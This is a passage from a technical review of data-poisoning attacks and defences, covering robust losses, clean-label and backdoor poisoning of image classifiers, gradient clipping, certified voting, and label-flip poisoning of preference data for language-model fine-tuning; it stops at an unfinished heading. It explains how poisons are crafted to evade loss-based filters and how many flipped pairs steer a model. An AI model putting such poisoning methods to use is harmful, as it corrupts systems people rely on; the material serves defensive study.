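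Their classifier was linear and used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which grows linearly for wrong answers. This limits a label's influence on training but doesn't reduce it as the prediction gets more wrong. The number of input features probably matters too. A text classifier can have thousands, one for each word, and the earlier calculation for clipped gradients suggests that as the number of features grows, aligned poisoned examples of ordinary length can make up a smaller share of the training data and still succeed.

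### Newer losses and adversarial training

Recent losses have largely overcome slow learning. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) proposes a loss with two terms. One rewards a high probability for the recorded label and low probabilities for the other classes. The other compares the recorded label with each other class in turn, which penalises raising the probability of a wrong label if the probabilities of unrelated classes rise with it. The table gives test accuracies, in per cent, for cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy and BEF, a version of this loss.

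| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | BEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 71.4 | 64.6 | 71.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% random flips | 23.0 | 46.1 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flips that depend on the class | 73.6 | 72.8 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% errors that depend on the image | 37.2 | 52.7 | 76.1 |
| Clothing1M, a million clothing photos with real label errors | 68.0 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

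The new loss matches cross-entropy on clean labels, which the older bounded losses often could not do. Generalised cross-entropy did not help when each class had its own pattern of errors and the wrong labels no longer cancelled out. On the real label errors in Clothing1M, the best loss beat cross-entropy by only two points.

Hu and Ma also reran an older method that bounds cross-entropy by limiting the size of the logits, so that p can't fall below a certain value. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) introduced the method and reports that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.4% to 86.6% when the errors depended on the image. In Hu and Ma's tests with 40% errors of this kind, it raised accuracy from 57.9% to 68.0%, while generalised cross-entropy reached 79.9%. The settings of the two studies differ, but the method's smaller gain in Hu and Ma's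 tests suggests that gains from a new loss depend a good deal on how the network is trained.

The theory behind the newer losses replaces symmetry with a looser condition. A loss is "asymmetric", in Hu and Ma's sense, if the prediction that minimises a weighted sum of its values over the labels always favours the label with the largest weight. Such a loss tolerates many kinds of error as long as the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of input. It gives no protection once an attacker has made a wrong label the most common one for some kind of input, as with the relabelled cats. None of Hu and Ma's tests used labels chosen by an attacker. Even so, networks trained with two earlier robust losses learned quickly at first and then, in several settings, stalled or lost accuracy as they began to fit the wrong labels.

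Another approach is to simulate the attacker during training. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, treat training as a repeated game, using support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundary depends on only some of the training examples. In each round, the simulated attacker flips labels that most affect the boundary, and the model then updates to recover. As the attacker's budget grew, the method stayed more accurate than the other robust methods they tested and the language model RoBERTa. The simulated attacker changes only labels, so the defence does not address poisoned examples whose labels are correct.

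## Targeted and backdoor poisoning of neural networks

A targeted attack or a backdoor needs to change only a few of a model's outputs, and it can do so without changing average accuracy. Robust losses offer little protection. The poison can outnumber the clean data relevant to the target even when it makes up a tiny share of the whole training set. Many poisoned examples also never have a large loss, so a cap on large losses does not affect them.

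### Contamination near the target

Suppose a moderation model scores messages from 0 (harmless) to 1 (banned). A company's name appears in 5 of the 10,000 clean training messages, all scored 0. An attacker adds 10 messages that contain the name and have a score of 1. The model is linear, with a coefficient b for the name. The other words already explain the rest of each score, so these 15 messages alone determine b.

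The poison is 0.1% of the training set but 67% of the messages that contain the name. Squared loss gives the average of the 15 scores, b = 0.67. Under Huber loss with δ = 0.1, each clean message pulls b down with at most 0.1, or 0.5 in total. The poisoned messages balance this when

10 · (1 − b) = 0.5, which gives b = 0.95

Huber loss has brought the attacker closer to the goal than squared loss did. The result depends on which group is larger:

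| Poisoned messages | Share of all messages | Squared loss | Huber loss (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.50 | anything from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Huber loss protects the coefficient well when there are fewer than five poisons. With more than five, the clean messages have the large residuals, so the loss limits their influence instead. A smaller δ makes this worse because it moves the estimate towards the median score of the 15 messages, which is 1. A trimmed loss that starts from the squared-loss fit drops the five clean messages first, because their residuals are 0.67 and those of the ten poisons are 0.33.

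The owner is unlikely to notice. If the name is as rare in new messages as in the clean training data, only one message in 2,000 gets a wrong score, and the average error rises by about 0.0005.

The relabelled cats and the attacks on nonparametric regression both worked by making false records a majority in one region. In a neural network, which has no single coefficient for a rare feature, examples with similar internal representations affect each other's predictions. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes targeted attacks as interfering with features that matter for classifying the target but that the model hardly uses elsewhere.

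### Poison with correct labels

An attacker does not need false labels to poison a model. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who may add only correctly labelled examples and wants the model to misclassify one chosen test input.

In one of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is always negative. The training examples divide the line into gaps, and the learning algorithm labels only the longest gap positive. An attacker who wants a false positive at a certain point adds correctly labelled examples to the other gaps until the gap around that point is the longest. This works for any point that is not already in the training set. The overall error stays small, because even the longest gap is short when there are many examples.

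The fitted model in this example agrees with every training example, clean or poisoned, so a robust loss has no residuals to cap. Choosing a different model that also fits the data does help. An algorithm that picks the shortest interval consistent with the examples leaves only about one point in m open to attack, where m is the number of training examples.

Blum and colleagues call the share of test inputs that an attacker could flip in this way the attackable rate. For linear classifiers with two or more input variables, no algorithm can guarantee a low rate if the data may lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary. A gap around the boundary makes a guarantee possible, but the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables. The problem is easier if the attacker can add at most t examples. A class of models with VC dimension d (a measure of complexity)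 then needs about dt/ε training examples to reach an attackable rate of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and 100 poisoned examples, an attackable rate of 1% takes about 100,000 training examples.

Practical clean-label attacks on image classifiers make small changes to correctly labelled images. In a feature-collision attack, the altered image looks unchanged to a person, but the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the target, the image the attacker wants misclassified. When the network learns the altered image's label, it also tends to give that label to the target.

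Gradient matching, which Geiping (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*, works on the training step itself. Let x_t be the target image and y_adv the false label that the attacker wants for it. The attacker can't put this pair in the training set, because a human checker would see that the label is wrong. But training on it would move the parameters in a certain direction, and other images can produce a similar movement. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that, roughly,

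∇ℓ(x_t, y_adv) ≈ average of ∇ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) over the poisoned images

where Δᵢ is the small change to image i. Each step that lowers the loss on the poisoned images then also lowers the loss on the false pair. It was the first attack to cause a chosen misclassification in a modern network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset of photographs.

The attack aligns the gradients of the poisoned images with the target's gradient. Per-example clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, so each poisoned image has less influence but still pushes the model the way the attacker intended.

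Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested whether poisoned images stand out by their loss. They used CIFAR-10 training sets with 500 gradient-matching poisons (1% of the data), in which no pixel was changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They tried different combinations to find the smallest group of poisons that made the attack succeed, which was only about 8% of them in networks trained from scratch. These effective poisons were not the examples with the highest loss. Trimming, or dropping high-loss examples during training, removed a larger share of the clean images and failed to eliminate the effective poisons, which is direct evidence against it as a defence here.

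### Backdoors that a network learns early

Backdoored images can have smaller losses than clean ones during training, even though their labels are typically false. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The poisoned images' loss fell much faster in every case, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

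The trigger makes poisoned images easy to learn. To classify a clean photograph, the network has to learn what a horse or a ship looks like in many poses and settings. To classify a poisoned one, it only has to find the trigger, which always goes with the same label. An attacker could choose a trigger that is harder to learn, but the attack would be less effective or need more poisoned images.

Once the network has learned the trigger, it fits the poisoned images well, so a robust loss gives them full weight. Difficult clean images have larger losses and are more likely to be down-weighted. The bounded classification losses should share this weakness, as with crafted label flips.

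Li and colleagues built a defence that treats very low losses as suspicious. It has two stages:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, the training stops each example's loss from settling below 0.5, a level at which the model gives the recorded label a probability of 61%. If the loss falls below this, the next step pushes it up again. Poisoned images still tend to get below the level because the network learns them so fast.
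2. The 1% of examples with the lowest losses then go into a separate set. For the remaining passes, training lowers the loss on the other examples and raises it on this set, which breaks the link between the trigger and the label.

Most of the poison stays in the training data throughout. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and the models' average accuracy was 84.8%, slightly higher than without the defence. It did worst against an attack that still succeeded 30% of the time. When half of the images carried a simple patch trigger, separating 1% of the data still reduced the success rate to 5%.

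Later work shows that networks do not always learn backdoors first. *BackdoorBench* (2024) repeated the loss measurements with a different network. The loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and more so with more poison or a stronger trigger. But in some tests of BadNets, the standard patch attack, the loss was no lower on poisoned images than on clean ones. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which adds an extra branch to the network to absorb the backdoor, reports a similar difficulty with weak attacks. With 1% poison, its method was less able to tell two common triggers from ordinary features that are easy to learn. Accuracy on normal images was also somewhat lower, though the defence still blocked most of the backdoor.

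An attacker can also design poisoned images to have ordinary losses. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor that works with 0.05% poison, or 25 images of birds among the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. Against this attack, Li and colleagues' defence set aside 500 images, of which only three were birds and none was poisoned. The backdoor still succeeded 98% of the time. With ten times as much poison, three of the 500 images set aside were poisoned, the backdoor succeeded every time, and accuracy fell from 89% to 75% because the second stage was unlearning clean data. The poisoned images had losses similar to those of the clean ones, so neither dropping high-loss images nor dropping low-loss images would find them.

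### Few direct tests of robust losses

Few researchers have tested a robust loss directly against a backdoor. Work on generalised cross-entropy and similar losses mostly studies wrong labels without triggers. The clearest test is *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018), which trains neural networks by alternating, as TRIM does, between fitting the model and selecting the data to fit it on.

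In each test, the experimenters stamped an L or an X on images of one class and labelled them as a second class. The stamped images made up 5% of the second class, or about 0.5% of all the data. The method kept 98% of the examples in each round, so it could drop all of the poisoned images along with some clean ones. It ran four rounds with early stopping and one round of full training.

| Classes | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, trimmed loss |
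|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 97.5% | 0.1% |
| 9 to 4 | 96.3% | 0.6% |
| 6 to 0 | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 to 8 | 97.9% | 1.2% |

Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 90%. The trimmed loss can only have worked if the stamped images had higher losses than most clean ones, which appears to contradict Li and colleagues' result. The share of poison probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, and a network trained on so many triggers learns them almost at once. With 0.5%, the network may still be treating the stamped images as mislabelled photographs when training stops. That would fit *BackdoorBench*'s finding that less poison means slower learning. It would also explain why the trimmed loss performed poorly without early stopping, when the network had time to learn the trigger before the method ranked the examples.

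A large network can have enough spare capacity to reach almost no loss on every training example. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis that includes a theory of backdoors, relates them to this spare capacity. A backdoor is possible when the class of models contains one that is right on ordinary data and has also memorised the attacker's unusual examples. Such a model has near-zero loss on both the clean and the poisoned data, so it comes close to minimising squared loss, Huber loss, cross-entropy and the bounded losses all at once. Changing the loss function changes the path training takes, and perhaps which well-fitting model it reaches, but it doesn't rule out the backdoored one.

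Dropping examples with high losses can work against rare, crudely mislabelled triggers, and penalising low losses can work against common triggers. A defender who does not know which attack to expect can't tell from the losses alone which rule to use.

### Clipping gradients

Clipping each example's gradient also limits that example's influence on training, and researchers have tested it on neural networks more thoroughly. Hong and colleagues used differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method designed for privacy that clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C and then adds random noise to the sum. They varied C and the noise separately.

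In their targeted experiments, they first trained a model on clean data, then added clean-label poison and continued training. The attacker knew the model's parameters. With a single poisoned example, clipping without noise gave these results:

- For logistic regression on shopping records, C = 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%, and accuracy fell by less than a tenth.
- For a small network on pictures of clothes, C = 1 left the attacker with a success rate of 1%, for a 4% loss of accuracy.
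- For a larger network on CIFAR-10, C = 0.1 reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost about half of its accuracy.

Clipping suits this setting because a model that has already learned the clean data has small gradients on it, while a single new poison has a much larger one. In one successful attack, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as the clean ones, and clipping with a little noise reduced the ratio to 1.1.

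Allowing the attacker to use several poisons undid most of the benefit. In the logistic regression test, the success rate stayed above 94% at every value of C. Tightening C from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4, which is still few. The capped effects of several poisons add up when they push the model in the same direction, so an attacker can make up for a tighter cap by adding more poisons.

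Adding noise stopped the attack with several poisons, reducing its success rate in the same test to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) cites Hong and colleagues as showing that noise is the main source of DP-SGD's protection. That describes the tests with several poisons better than those with one, where clipping alone provided most of the protection.

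Hong and colleagues also tested clipping against indiscriminate attacks on a two-class logistic regression. When the attacker added randomly mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, a cap of C = 4 reduced the drop in accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against an optimised attack with the same amount of poison, a tighter cap of C = 2 increased the drop from 18% to 22%. As with Huber regression on poisoned house prices, the cap seems to have limited the influence of the clean examples more than that of the poison.

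### When the large loss belongs to the honest example

Poisoning can also reveal what is in a model's training data. In *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), the attacker wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular record, such as a photograph, and adds several copies of it with a wrong label to the training data. If the real photograph is not in the training set, the model learns the wrong label. If it is, the one correctly labelled example strongly counteracts the mislabelled copies, which noticeably changes the model's confidence.

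In one case, an attacker added 16 mislabelled copies of a picture of a ship to the training data. The model then gave the correct label a probability between 0.4% and 28.5% if it had also trained on the correctly labelled picture, and between 0% and 2.4% if it had not. Without the poison, both probabilities were above 99.9%, so the attacker could learn almost nothing about whether the model had trained on the picture. Across 250 pictures, adding eight mislabelled copies of each raised the share of training pictures that the attacker could identify from 7% to 59%, while the attacker wrongly identified one in a thousand of the others as training pictures.

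Here a cap on the loss helps, because the correctly labelled example has the large loss and the attack relies on its influence on the model. Tramèr and colleagues limited each example's cross-entropy loss to 1 by scaling it down before computing the gradient. Poisoning then increased the attacker's success only moderately, and using more than one mislabelled copy made the attack less effective. The cap hardly affected the attack without poisoning.

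Reducing the cap to 0.001 made that ordinary attack little better than guessing. But at this setting poisoning again improved the attacker's success, by up to three times, and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%.

The moderate cap also failed against a broader attack. Tramèr and colleagues considered two parties who each supply half of the training data, one of whom is an attacker. The attacker gives all its examples the same label, which turns most of the other party's examples into outliers. When the attacker identified half of the other party's examples, it wrongly flagged only 3% of examples outside the training data, compared with 24% without poisoning. Capping the loss at 1 made no difference to the attack's success, and tighter caps severely reduced the model's accuracy.

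### Looking at how examples relate to each other

The direction of an example's gradient might reveal poisoning that the size of its loss or gradient does not. Yang and colleagues noticed that effective gradient-matching poisons become isolated early in training, with gradients that differ from those of their class and from one another. This happens because each poison starts as a different image and needs its own path towards the target's gradient.

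Their defence, EPIC, trains normally for 10 to 30 passes and then repeats the following steps every few passes:

1. Within each class, choose a set of representative examples whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the rest. The set is 10% to 30% of the data.
2. Assign every example to the nearest representative.
3. Drop any representative to which no other example was assigned.

To save time, EPIC compares only the gradients at the network's last layer. The next table compares EPIC with other defences against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, after 40 passes through the data.

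| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 minutes |
| DP-SGD (clipping and noise) | 2% | 70.3% | 16 minutes |
| Training on simulated poison | 1% | 90.7% | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 minutes |

With 200 passes, the attack's success rate without a defence rose to 45%. EPIC reduced it to about 2%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients, reducing its success rate from 79% to 12%.

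EPIC depends on the poisons being isolated, but ten false messages that all mention the same company would have similar gradients, so they would form their own cluster and stay in the data. Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows about the defence would have to create such clusters. They argue that this would take a great deal of computation for gradient matching, but they did not test it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues object more generally that an attacker can build poison that scores low on any measure of abnormality a filter uses.

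Their own method trains on simulated poison. In each batch, it picks some examples as stand-in targets and runs a few steps of a real poisoning attack that tries to make the model misclassify them. It then trains on the altered examples and the targets together, all with their correct labels, so the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. The defender doesn't need to identify any poisoned data, but has to choose in advance how large a change to the inputs to defend against. The repeated attacks cause the eightfold increase in training time.

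### Guarantees for single predictions

The guarantees for Huber regression bound the average error or the distance between two sets of parameters. Protection against a targeted attack requires a guarantee that no attacker within certain limits could have changed a particular prediction. Such a guarantee is called a certificate, and the usual way to obtain one is to train many models on random parts of the data and have them vote.

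Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a general version. The attacker may alter up to m of the n training examples, and there are separate limits on how far each input can move, whether labels can change, and how far the test input can move. The last limit allows for a backdoor trigger. The defender does the following:

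1. Draw k training examples at random, with replacement.
2. Add random noise to their inputs and, if labels are also at risk, change some labels at random.
3. Train a model on this sample and apply it to the test input, also with noise added.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common answer.

Altering m examples changes the probabilities of the random training sets that step 2 can produce. An f-divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A bound on the divergence between the original and altered probabilities also limits how far the votes could have moved. The prediction is certified if the leading answer would still win after the worst possible move.

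The simplest f-divergence is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Suppose an attacker has altered 0.1% of the training set, as in the moderation example, and each model trains on k = 100 examples. Without any noise, an altered example matters only if the sample contains it, and the chance of this is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Each answer's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 9.5 percentage points, and the prediction is safe if the leading answer is more than 19 points ahead. This holds however the poison works, whether or not the poisoned examples have large losses or form a majority near the target, because more than 90% of the models were trained without them. Those models were probably also trained without the five genuine messages, so with this protection the model loses most of what it could have learned about rare cases.

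Adding noise improves the certificate if the attacker can only make small changes. Let each altered input move by at most a distance e, and let the noise be normal with standard deviation σ. If a sample contains s altered examples, the two versions of it differ in total variation by at most 2Φ(e√s/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is again the normal probability function. The overall bound is the average over s:

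τ = Σ P(s) · [2Φ(e√s/(2σ)) − 1]

where P(s) is the probability that s of the k drawn examples are altered ones. With e = 1 and σ = 0.5, the bound in the example falls from 9.5 to 6.6 points. For a backdoor, the term e²s inside the square root gains the square of the allowed change to the test input. That change affects every vote, including those of models that never saw any poison, so backdoors are harder to certify. Rose and Oprea use sharper divergences than total variation, which makes more predictions certifiable.

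Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose classification provably no permitted attack could change. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, it stayed above 45% against a clean-label backdoor with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier certificate, RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling from it, gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5% poisoning.

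This is weak in absolute terms. A model that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would be right on about half of these images, and no poison could change its answers. The permitted changes were also small. Each input could move by a distance of at most 1, equivalent to turning one black pixel white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adding a patch of nine white pixels to a black background moves the input by a distance of 3, so the guarantee does not cover it.

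The noise loses most of its benefit when inputs can change by larger amounts. On the full set of handwritten digits with a fixed noise level, the certificate was much stronger than that of plain sampling when inputs could move by 1, but almost the same when they could move by 2. Label noise improved on plain sampling only in tasks with two classes, where it extended the certificates for 1s and 7s to 3.5% poison. The method also needs a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

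## Flipped preferences and poisoned text in language-model training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on smaller datasets. One common kind is the preference dataset, in which each record contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person or another model preferred. An annotator who wants to steer the model can flip the labels on some records.

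Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such records to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

### A loss with a built-in cap

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. Let y₊ be the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. DPO computes a margin,

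m = log[π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − log[π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)]

which is positive when training has raised the preferred answer more than the rejected one. (The usual formula also multiplies the margin by a constant, which is 1 here to keep things short.) The loss is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This is the logistic loss from classification, with the same built-in cap: the size of its slope, 1 − σ(m), never exceeds 1.

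The effect of flipping a label is easiest to see in a log-linear model, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ is a fixed list of features of length at most 1. If v is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference, the gradient for one pair is −(1 − σ(m))·v. Flipping the label reverses the signs of both m and v, so the gradient becomes σ(m)·v. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that the change is exactly v, whatever the current parameters are. If the model gives the true preference a probability of 0.9, the honest pair's gradient is −0.1v and the flipped pair's is 0.9v.

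The damage from a flip therefore depends only on how far apart the two answers are. This is the same leverage problem as in regression, but milder because v can't be longer than 2. In a real language model, the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities takes the place of v and changes during training.

### How many pairs an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular set of parameters, and the average clean gradient there has length g. The shifts from the flipped pairs must cancel this gradient, and each shift has length at most 2, so the attacker must flip at least a fraction g/2 of the pairs. If g is 0.1, that is 5%. The actual fraction may be much higher, because the attacker can only flip existing pairs, and the shifts from those pairs may not point in the directions needed.

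Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds new pairs instead. Their version of DPO has an extra penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², for moving away from the reference model. Let u be the difference between the target parameters and the reference parameters. An added pair has margin m = u·v at the target, and the inner product of its gradient with u is

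−m / (1 + eᵐ)

This never falls below −0.28, the same limit that Lu and colleagues found for logistic regression. If there are no honest pairs, the attacker only needs to overcome the penalty, which takes about λ‖u‖²/0.28 pairs. With λ = 1 and a target at distance 10 from the reference, the attacker needs about 360 pairs. Nika and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds for this case, with a small allowance for an attacker who accepts a model near the target.

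Honest pairs raise the number. If N of them resist the target with an average strength of G along u, the attacker needs about

(λ‖u‖² + N·G) / 0.28

With 100,000 honest pairs and G = 0.01, the figure of 360 poisoned pairs rises to about 4,000. For a fixed target that conflicts with the honest data, the amount of poison grows in proportion to the dataset. Nika and colleagues prove that about this many pairs are enough. Their general lower bound is much weaker because it subtracts N from the number needed without honest data, which makes it meaningless on large datasets.

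They also conclude that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF does, because the number of pairs needed to overcome the penalty grows with the square of the distance. However, the standard DPO loss has no such penalty, and their comparison is informative only when the target is very distant or the honest dataset is small.

### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

Since the length of v doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, a defender can calculate it from poisoned data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this in a defence called Trim-K:

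1. Choose K, an upper limit on the number of flipped pairs.
2. Compute the length of v for every pair.
3. Remove the K pairs with the greatest lengths.
4. Run ordinary DPO on the rest.

Unlike TRIM, the method ignores the residuals and does not try to identify false labels. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but weights the K longest by exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where r is the pair's rank by length and τ controls how quickly the weights fall.

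The paper proves a bound that holds for any choice of K flips. Let S be the sum of the K greatest lengths and s the greatest length that remains after trimming. The gradient that Trim-K uses then differs from the clean one by at most

(S + K·s)/N + K·s/(N − K)

The first term is the error from discarding unflipped pairs, and the second is the error from flipped pairs that trimming misses. But under ordinary DPO, K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller than the first term alone. The bound therefore does not show that trimming is better than not trimming. Trimming helps only if the long pairs mostly agree with the rest of the data, so that removing them changes little.

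### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

The main experiment uses 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A small frozen network turns each prompt and answer into 384 features, and DPO trains a log-linear model, rather than a full language model, on these features. The network's input is limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In 35,256 pairs the two answers have identical features, perhaps because a long prompt filled the limit, so flipping those pairs has no effect.

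The attacker flips 48,000 pairs in one of three ways: at random, by choosing the longest pairs, or by aiming at a target. The target is the reflection of the clean model through the reference model, so that training moves about as far as it should but in the opposite direction. The attack builds its set one pair at a time, choosing the pair whose direction best matches the gap that remains. (The rule as printed ranks pairs by the absolute value of the match, so it can select pairs that point the wrong way. A better attack may exist.)

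The table shows the KL divergence between each trained model and the one that plain DPO learns on clean data, computed over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means the two models give identical probabilities. The "penalty" is the kind Nika and colleagues use. The last four rows are earlier robust versions of DPO.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Longest pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
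| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
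| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the longest pairs because it removes exactly those pairs. The remaining 0.018 is the harm from losing that data, and Trim-K does the same harm if it removes 48,000 pairs from a clean dataset. The first column shows zero because the defender is assumed to know there is no attack and to set K to 0.

Trim-K did worse than plain DPO against the targeted flips. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among the 48,000 longest, so trimming reduced the flipped share of the data only from 30% to 25% and discarded 27,768 honest pairs. The penalty gave most of the protection here, cutting the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it further only to 0.118.

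rDPO corrects for random flips at a known rate, and the experimenters gave it the true rate of 30%. Its loss then simplifies to −log σ(m) − 0.75m. Every pair, flipped or not, gets an additional pull of 0.75 toward its recorded label, which raises the cap on the slope from 1 to 1.75. This pull makes up for the signal that random flips cancel, and rDPO did best when flips were random, but the pull also amplifies the effect of targeted flips.

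Dr.DPO reduces the weight of pairs with a high loss. With the setting in this experiment, it minimises −log of the average σ(m), which has the same minimum as absolute error, the symmetric loss from classification. The experiment therefore directly tests a bounded loss on attacker-chosen labels, and the loss more than tripled the damage from targeted flips. As with the crafted label flips on images, the unflipped pairs probably ended up with the high losses.

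WDPO and KLDPO stayed about 0.1 from the clean model in every column, including the one without an attack. WDPO's extra term discourages movement away from the reference model, so it limits what the model learns from true labels as well as false ones. KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, which is the opposite of what a robust loss does.

Yang, Xu and Lai also ran the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three preference datasets. With 5% of the labels flipped, plain DPO ended up closer to the clean model than any penalised method on all three datasets. At 20% and 30%, the penalised methods were closer. Trim-K without the penalty was hardly ever better than plain DPO, and in a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, it usually did best with K set to zero.

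In a small test with a nonlinear model, where the lengths change during training, Trim-K with the penalty scored 0.115 under a 30% targeted attack, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone (lower is better). Recomputing the lengths every 500 steps improved the Trim-K result to 0.106. None of these tests included new pairs written by the attacker or a backdoor trigger, and the targeted attack was designed against plain DPO. The comparison also leaves out per-example gradient clipping, which would limit both the slope and the length.

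### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training minimises the loss on the worst dataset within some distance of the recorded one. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the idea only to the preferences. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first answer, and lets an imagined adversary move it by up to

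√(ρ·q(1 − q))

in whichever direction raises the loss, where ρ sets the adversary's strength. With q = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, for example, the adversary can lower the probability to 0.45. The model then learns not to be confident about pairs on which people are divided.

The adjustment disappears when q is 0 or 1. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO, so it does not protect against flipped labels unless the developer first softens them, for instance by replacing 1 with 0.95. Kim and colleagues' benchmark tests the method on random noise that moves every preference towards its opposite at the same rate, with no attacker choosing pairs.

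Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, do test chosen flips, and on a real language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct. The part of their method that deals with labels allows the adversary to flip each one with probability up to ρ, which gives the loss

−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

For ρ below one half, this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.2, the best margin is 1.39, where σ(m) is 80%, whereas plain DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the model ranks a flipped pair opposite to its label, m is negative and the extra term is zero, so the pair's gradient is the same as in plain DPO. Any protection therefore comes from limiting overconfidence.

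Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the pairs in a dataset of short emotional texts, either at random or by choosing the pairs with the greatest difference in quality according to a reward model. They measured how often the trained model agreed with clean test preferences. Every method lost accuracy as more pairs were flipped. rDPO did best against random flips, where TPO generally beat plain DPO. Against the chosen flips, Dr.DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at higher ones. This fits the pattern for other bounded losses, which help while most examples are honest but can do harm when they aren't. Jian and Yang tuned every method on clean validation data, which a victim of poisoning may not have. Their simulated attack also aimed to lower accuracy in general, so the experiment does not show how well TPO would resist attacks that use a chosen target or a trigger.

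### A fixed number of poisoned documents

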